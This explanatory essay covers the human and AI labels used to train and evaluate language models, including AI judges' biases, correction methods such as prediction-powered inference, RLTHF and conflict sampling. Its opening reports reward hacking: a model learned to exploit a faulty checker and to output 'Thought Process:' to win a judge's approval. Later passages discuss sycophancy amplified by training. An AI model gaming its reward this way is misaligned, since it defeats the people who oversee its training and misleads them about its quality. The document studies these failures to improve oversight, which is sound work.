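Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled test, a checker was deliberately set to accept any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A similar failure occurred without a deliberate fault when an AI judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

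In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the test used to measure accuracy contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should have slowed learning rather than reversed it, so the judges' mistakes were probably systematic.

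These figures come from tasks with reference answers, so they don't set a general pass mark, and a developer can't compare them with the roughly 73% agreement between human annotators on open-ended preferences. Accuracy on a fixed test is also only a rough guide to how well a checker will work in training. One checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based program improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A judge's accuracy can also change with the answers it grades. One judge correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

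A written standard can fail even if the judge applies it correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a model to give medical answers, using a strong AI judge to score them against a rubric. The judge's errors did not grow during training. But when other AI judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78% of prompts. The rubric had evidently left out something those judges valued, and a more accurate judge would not have corrected that omission.

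### Which labels can AI replace?

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace most human judgements of whether an answer is correct. People still have to inspect a sample of the answers the checker accepts and rejects, and repeat this during training as the model's answers change. These checks don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a program is easy to maintain, so those qualities need another source of feedback.

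AI labels also look good enough for much of the training data when people can state the standard in advance and broadly agree on how to apply it. The hate-speech study supports using them this way, as long as people supply the test labels and examine the errors by topic, because an overall score would not have shown the problem with border control.

The case for human labels is stronger when a model has trouble perceiving the difference between two answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing answers about images and videos. Current models may no longer have this weakness, but the result is a reason to test them on the same kind of material.

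For expert work without a measurable result, such as research proposals, current AI judges are a poor substitute for careful experts, and a single expert's quick verdict is not much better. If the labels matter, experts need time to discuss their disagreements, which makes each label more expensive.

On questions of taste and values, an AI label is a prediction of what people would say, and the developer can check it only by asking them. Even accurate predictions can distort the result, because if the AI always picks the majority's choice, its labels leave out the minority's preferences, as a majority vote among annotators does.

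## Where should limited human judgement be spent?

A few hundred human labels can be more useful for correcting AI labels than on their own. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old one's, and the true rate is 50%. An AI judge labels 10,000 pairs but overstates this rate by five percentage points on average. Its typical error is about five points, and more AI labels would not reduce it. Human annotators without this bias label 400 pairs. Their estimate is unbiased, but with so few labels its typical error is 2.5 points.

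Now suppose the AI judge also labels those 400 pairs and agrees with the annotators on 90% of them. The developer can use these pairs to measure the judge's lean and subtract it:

estimate = average AI label − average of (AI label − human label)

The first average covers the 10,000 pairs and the second covers the 400. The typical error is now

√(0.0975/400 + 0.2475/10,000) ≈ 0.016

Here 0.0975 is the variance of the difference between the two labels on a pair, and 0.2475 is the variance of the AI labels. Without the AI labels, annotators would need to provide about 930 labels for the same precision.

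Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for sciences such as proteomics, where AI predictions are plentiful and laboratory measurements are scarce. It assumes nothing about how accurate the AI is, but it does assume that the human labels are correct.

The correction therefore fails if the annotators share the judge's lean. Suppose the new model writes longer answers and the annotators, like the judge, choose it five percentage points too often because of the length. The two averages then match, the measured lean is zero, and the estimate stays at 55%.

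Testing a correction against the same labels also can't show whether it removed a real bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes removing an AI judge's preference for length on SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores. Longer summaries had higher human scores, and the correction made the judge worse at picking the best ones (0.52 before and 0.43 after, on 20 articles). The scores would look the same whether the longer summaries were really better or the people scoring them shared the judge's preference for length.

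### How many labels does the correction save?

The saving depends on how closely the AI labels follow the human ones. The table repeats the example at lower rates of agreement, with the same five-point lean. For comparison, the 400 human labels alone have a typical error of 0.025.

| AI agreement with human labels | Typical error, full correction | Typical error, best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.016 | 0.015 |
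| 80% | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 73% | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 63% | 0.031 | 0.024 |

Human annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time in the Reddit and InstructGPT projects. If an AI judge matched single human labels at that rate, using the full correction would be slightly worse than ignoring the AI. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the AI labels less weight when they are poor predictors. In the example, the best weight falls from 0.78 at 90% agreement to 0.45 at 73%.

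*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for estimating how many human labels AI scores can save when comparing two systems. If AI scores are plentiful, the share saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and AI score differences. A correlation of 0.8 saves about 64% of the labels, while 0.46 saves about 21%. Even an AI judge whose score differences are negatively correlated with people's can help, because the correction can use a negative weight.

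A judge that usually agrees with humans does not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 95% of a model's answers are safe, and a judge labels a random 95% of all the answers safe, it will be right 90.5% of the time and will label the correct share of answers safe overall. Its labels would still be useless for the correction, because they are unrelated to which answers are safe.

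In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a stricter limit for yes-or-no scores. If the judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the trusted labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters. When they tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers, the saving was always less than half. The worked example saves more only because its judge is right on 90% of pairs while the new model wins half of them.

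### Using the correction in training

So far the developer has estimated a single number, but training a policy involves many preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the training loss. The method calculates the DPO loss on the AI labels, then subtracts the average difference between the AI-label loss and the trusted-label loss on pairs that have both labels.

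One experiment used a small AI judge that was deliberately made to favour long summaries, so it agreed with the trusted labels only 63.1% of the time. The experiment varied the share of 14,764 prompts that had trusted labels. The table shows how often the trained model's summaries beat reference summaries.

| Share with trusted labels | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
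| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

With trusted labels for 10% of prompts, the corrected method did about as well as ordinary DPO did with trusted labels for 30%. Training entirely on trusted labels reached 81.6%, so the correction recovered only part of the loss. The trusted labels came from another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the results. A second AI judge, which had no part in the training, found smaller gains of 0.4 to 2.2 points.

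### Sending people the labels a reward model doubts

These corrections use a general sample of human labels. A developer can instead ask people to label the pairs that an AI judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following written criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they calculate how much higher it scores the answer that GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means the label fits patterns found throughout the data, while a gap near or below zero makes it doubtful.
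3. They reverse the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels with larger gaps. They leave out the remaining pairs.
5. They repeat the process with the new reward model.

The researchers ran this on a random quarter of the data, and people labelled 1% of the full dataset in each round. The reward model from the last round then labelled all the data. On Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%.

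They also trained models with DPO on labels from each source. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred these models' answers to those from the model before preference training.

| Source of labels | Anthropic-HH | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
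| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The paper describes this as matching full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the effort, but the "human" answers came from the existing datasets, not from new annotators. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the Reddit ones. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment.

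Every label that counted as correct therefore matched a reward model's judgement, which probably made the correct labels easier for another reward model to learn. The reversals may have removed honest minority views along with careless mistakes. Real annotators would reintroduce mistakes, and RLTHF would count each one four times. But the extra weight can't simply be dropped. In a test on Anthropic's data that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy reached 87.7% after five rounds, but only 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones.

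The results are good evidence that it takes fewer targeted labels than random ones to recover a consistent standard. They don't establish how many labels a developer would need from ordinary annotators.

### Sending people the conflicts between policy and reward

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of doubt to choose what people review. Its method, SHF-CAS, sends them responses that the reward model scores highly but the base policy is unlikely to write, or the reverse. In one case, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, probably because its training had not covered environmental harm.

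The method starts by sampling several answers to each prompt from the base policy, eight in the main experiments. It ranks them once by reward and once by the probability the policy gives them, and compares the two rankings using

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight answers form 28 pairs. If the rankings agree on 10 and disagree on 18, the result is −0.29. For prompts below a chosen threshold, the method then gives each answer a conflict score:

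|standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

Standardising a value means measuring how many standard deviations it is above or below the average for that prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 0.5 below, its conflict score is 2. People review the prompts with the highest average conflict scores until the budget runs out. The developer retrains the reward model on their feedback, trains the policy against the retrained model, and can repeat the process.

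Liu and colleagues tested this with AI models in place of people. On the helpfulness task, the policy scored −2.32 on a separate reward model after ordinary training, 1.03 after feedback on randomly chosen answers, and 3.36 after feedback on the same number of high-conflict answers. On the safety task, where lower is better, the corresponding scores were 3.92, −0.64 and −2.90.

These figures come from the strictest thresholds tested, which selected the fewest answers. Liu and colleagues take the success of a smaller, more extreme selection as evidence that conflicts are a good target. But random selection also improved on the safety task, from 2.27 to −0.64, as the number of labels fell, so something besides the choice of answers must have affected the results. The reward model that graded the policies also supplied the labels in these runs, though conflict sampling kept its lead when GPT-4o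 supplied them instead.

### Errors on which the models agree

RLTHF and SHF-CAS both direct human effort to cases where the models disagree, so they can miss errors that the models share. Suppose GPT-4o consistently favours longer answers. The reward model learns this pattern from GPT-4o's labels and gives those labels large positive gaps, so RLTHF treats them as reliable. A label that correctly favours a shorter answer may get a negative gap, and RLTHF could reverse it without human review.

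SHF-CAS can also miss errors that the base policy and reward model share. If the base policy readily flatters users and the reward model scores flattery highly, the method detects no conflict. Liu and colleagues consider agreement between the two low-risk because they assume the base policy is already strong. That assumption is reasonable for skills the base policy has mastered, but poor for habits that both models learned from similar human feedback.

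A random audit can find wrong AI labels even where models agree, because every pair has a chance of being selected. Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the AI label is wrong on 30% of those and on 4% of the other 9,000. If people review every disagreement, they correct 300 mistakes and leave 360 in the pairs where the models agree. A random audit of 400 of those pairs would find about 16 mistakes, giving an estimated error rate of 4%, plus or minus two points.

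Correcting 16 labels makes little difference, but finding what they have in common might. If 13 of the 16 wrongly favour the longer answer, the developer has found a skew that probably affects hundreds of other labels.

The targeted labels can't replace the audit. Anyone who looked only at the 1,000 disputed pairs would conclude that the AI was wrong 30% of the time, when its overall error rate is 6.6%. Prediction-powered inference would go wrong in the same way if the developer measured the judge's bias only on doubtful pairs. A developer can still sample some subjects more heavily, as long as it records each pair's chance of selection and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

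RLTHF checks some confident labels, on fewer than 0.1% of pairs, to catch a serious misunderstanding of the task. A sample that small would miss most narrower errors. Even in a random sample of 400 pairs, a mistake that affects one pair in 200 has a 13% chance of not appearing. Auditors also need more time or better information than the original annotators had.

### Does choosing informative pairs beat choosing at random?

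Active selection means choosing which pairs to label by how much the developer expects to learn from them. Researchers disagree about which pairs are most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. This fits the earlier formula p(1 − p), which also measures how much a label reveals about a reward difference and is largest for an even split.

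Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had more success with pairs that probably differ greatly in quality. They collected answers from 30 open models and used a group of small reward models to predict each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction was. They then paired an answer likely to be good with one likely to be bad. With as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, training on these pairs matched or beat training on pairs chosen by older methods.

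*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the response pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. It took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection. It did help one 2-billion-parameter model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed under random selection.

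Both experiments favoured large differences, so this preference can't explain their opposite results. The source of the answers is a more likely explanation. Thirty models produce answers of very different quality, so choosing well can help a lot. Oh and colleagues took all their answers from the policy in training, and suggest that a random sample of these was already informative enough.

AI models supplied the labels in both experiments, so choosing near-ties might work less well with people, who make more mistakes when answers are close. Pairs with clear differences are easier to judge but provide little information about contested questions. Neither strategy is a good way to find a skew, because a reward model can assign high confidence to a mistaken preference.

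### More prompts or more labels per prompt?

A developer with money for 1,000 labels could label 1,000 pairs once or 200 pairs five times. Suppose 80% of people prefer the new model's answer on half of all pairs and 20% prefer it on the other half, so the average is 50%. Labelling 1,000 pairs once estimates that average with a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. Labelling 200 pairs five times gives a typical error of 2.5 points, because 200 pairs represent the full set less accurately than 1,000 do.

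When new pairs cost little, it is therefore better to add pairs than to collect more labels for each one. If preparing a pair costs as much as four labels, perhaps because an expert has to write the prompt, the best choice in this example is about three labels per pair.

Repeated labels are also worth buying for test sets and audits, where each verdict has to be reliable. If annotators are independently wrong 16% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time and a majority of five about 3%. Collecting several labels per pair also lets the developer see which questions annotators disagree on.

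### Experts or crowds?

A developer can combine expert and crowd labels in the same way as human and AI labels, using the expert labels to correct the crowd labels. Suppose an expert label costs $10 and a crowd label costs 50 cents. With $4,000, the developer could buy 400 expert labels, for a typical error of 0.025. Alternatively, the same money could buy 200 expert labels and 4,000 crowd labels, with 200 of the crowd labels on the same pairs the experts labelled.

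If the crowd agrees with the experts on 90% of pairs and has a five-point lean, the best-weighted mixture of crowd and expert labels reduces the typical error to 0.022. At 80% agreement the error is 0.029, and the developer should have bought only expert labels. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit on savings also applies to crowdworkers. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's annotators and researchers suggests that crowd labels can be a weak substitute for expert judgement.

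The developer can also match people to questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews methods that select which comparisons to label and choose an annotator for each according to expertise. Matching by expertise makes most sense for questions of fact, as Coyne's distinction between kinds of evidence suggests.

### Keeping some labels for later

A developer who spends the whole labelling budget before training starts will have no labels for the answers the policy learns to give later. Reweighting the old labels can partly make up for this. Suppose half the answers in an early sample contained lists, and 90% of the current policy's do. The developer can count each answer with a list 1.8 times and each of the others 0.2 times, but 400 old labels then carry only about as much information as 244 new ones. Reweighting can't help with kinds of answers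 that the early sample didn't contain.

Lambert describes buying data in stages, with a supplier delivering labels in weekly batches and the first weeks serving mainly to refine the instructions. Teams should expect to throw away more of the early batches because of poor quality, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Suppliers may need weeks of notice for areas such as mathematics and programming, so a developer can't always delay an order until a better policy is ready.

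An early pilot is worthwhile because a misunderstanding takes less work to fix before most of the labels have been collected. Some of the later budget should go to a new random audit in each round, because a judge's accuracy can change as the policy's answers change.

Schulman suspects, as do Shapira and colleagues, that having strangers label the answers might reduce sycophancy. But Lambert points out that this is impractical in a conversation of several turns, where someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue. As a compromise, the person in the conversation could choose the replies, and strangers could label a random sample of the same turns afterwards.

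### Giving raters an AI assistant

An AI assistant could help annotators by finding a relevant passage, running a program or checking a link. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists this and asking people only easy questions among current proposals for dealing with unreliable labels, but says it is unclear how practical either would be at scale. If people judge only easy questions, the reward model has to extrapolate from those judgements to the hard ones.

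An assistant can also make human labels less independent. In the opening example, the AI judge disagreed with annotators on 10% of pairs and had a five-point lean. Suppose the annotators now see the judge's verdict first and adopt it on half of the pairs where they would have disagreed. Agreement rises to 95%, and the developer measures a lean of only 2.5 points. The corrected estimate looks more precise, because its typical sampling error falls from 0.016 to 0.012, but it is now 2.5 points too high because the correction removes only half of the lean.

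An assistant that gives annotators evidence they can check, such as a quotation or a test result, is safer than one that offers a verdict. Annotators could also record their own choice before seeing any help. To measure the assistant's influence, the developer could switch it off for a random share of pairs and have experts review a sample of pairs labelled with and without it.

### Reviewing the finished model

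Some problems are easier to see in a trained model than in its labels. In the earlier example, annotators choose one kind of answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. The developer would need about 2,500 labels to detect that tilt at three standard errors. After training at τ = 0.1, the policy gives that kind of answer 77% of the time, so about 30 of its answers would be enough if the developer already knew that the base policy's share was 50%.

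Reviewers may need to spot a habit that nobody has thought to count, so they should read answers both with and without a checklist. They should also compare the new model's answers with the previous model's, without knowing which is which. They should read whole conversations too, because flattery that seems harmless in one reply may become a problem over twenty. Random samples work best for finding common habits, but to find rare ones, testers need to play particular kinds of user.

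Problems found in a late review are hard to fix, because the developer may have to find the faulty labels and train again. A review also does no good if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Reviewers need the authority to delay a release and enough time to do so before the release date.

The table matches each kind of error with the human work most likely to reduce it.

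| Error | Human involvement that helps |
|---|---|
| Random slips in training labels | Labels on more pairs |
| Random slips in test sets and audits | Several independent labels per pair |
| A lean in the AI judge that people don't share | A random sample with both human and AI labels, used to correct the rest |
| Doubtful AI labels, or conflicts between policy and reward | Targeted human labels |
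| Errors on which the models agree | Random audits that include confident labels |
| Errors that most annotators share | Experts with more time, information or tools for checking |
| Answers with no settled preference behind them | Repeated questions to the same person, and clearer instructions |
| Missing or outnumbered groups | Recruitment from those groups, with several questions per person |
| Faults in new kinds of answer | Fresh labels and audits as the policy changes |
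| Habits that optimisation has enlarged | Review of the finished model by people who can delay its release |
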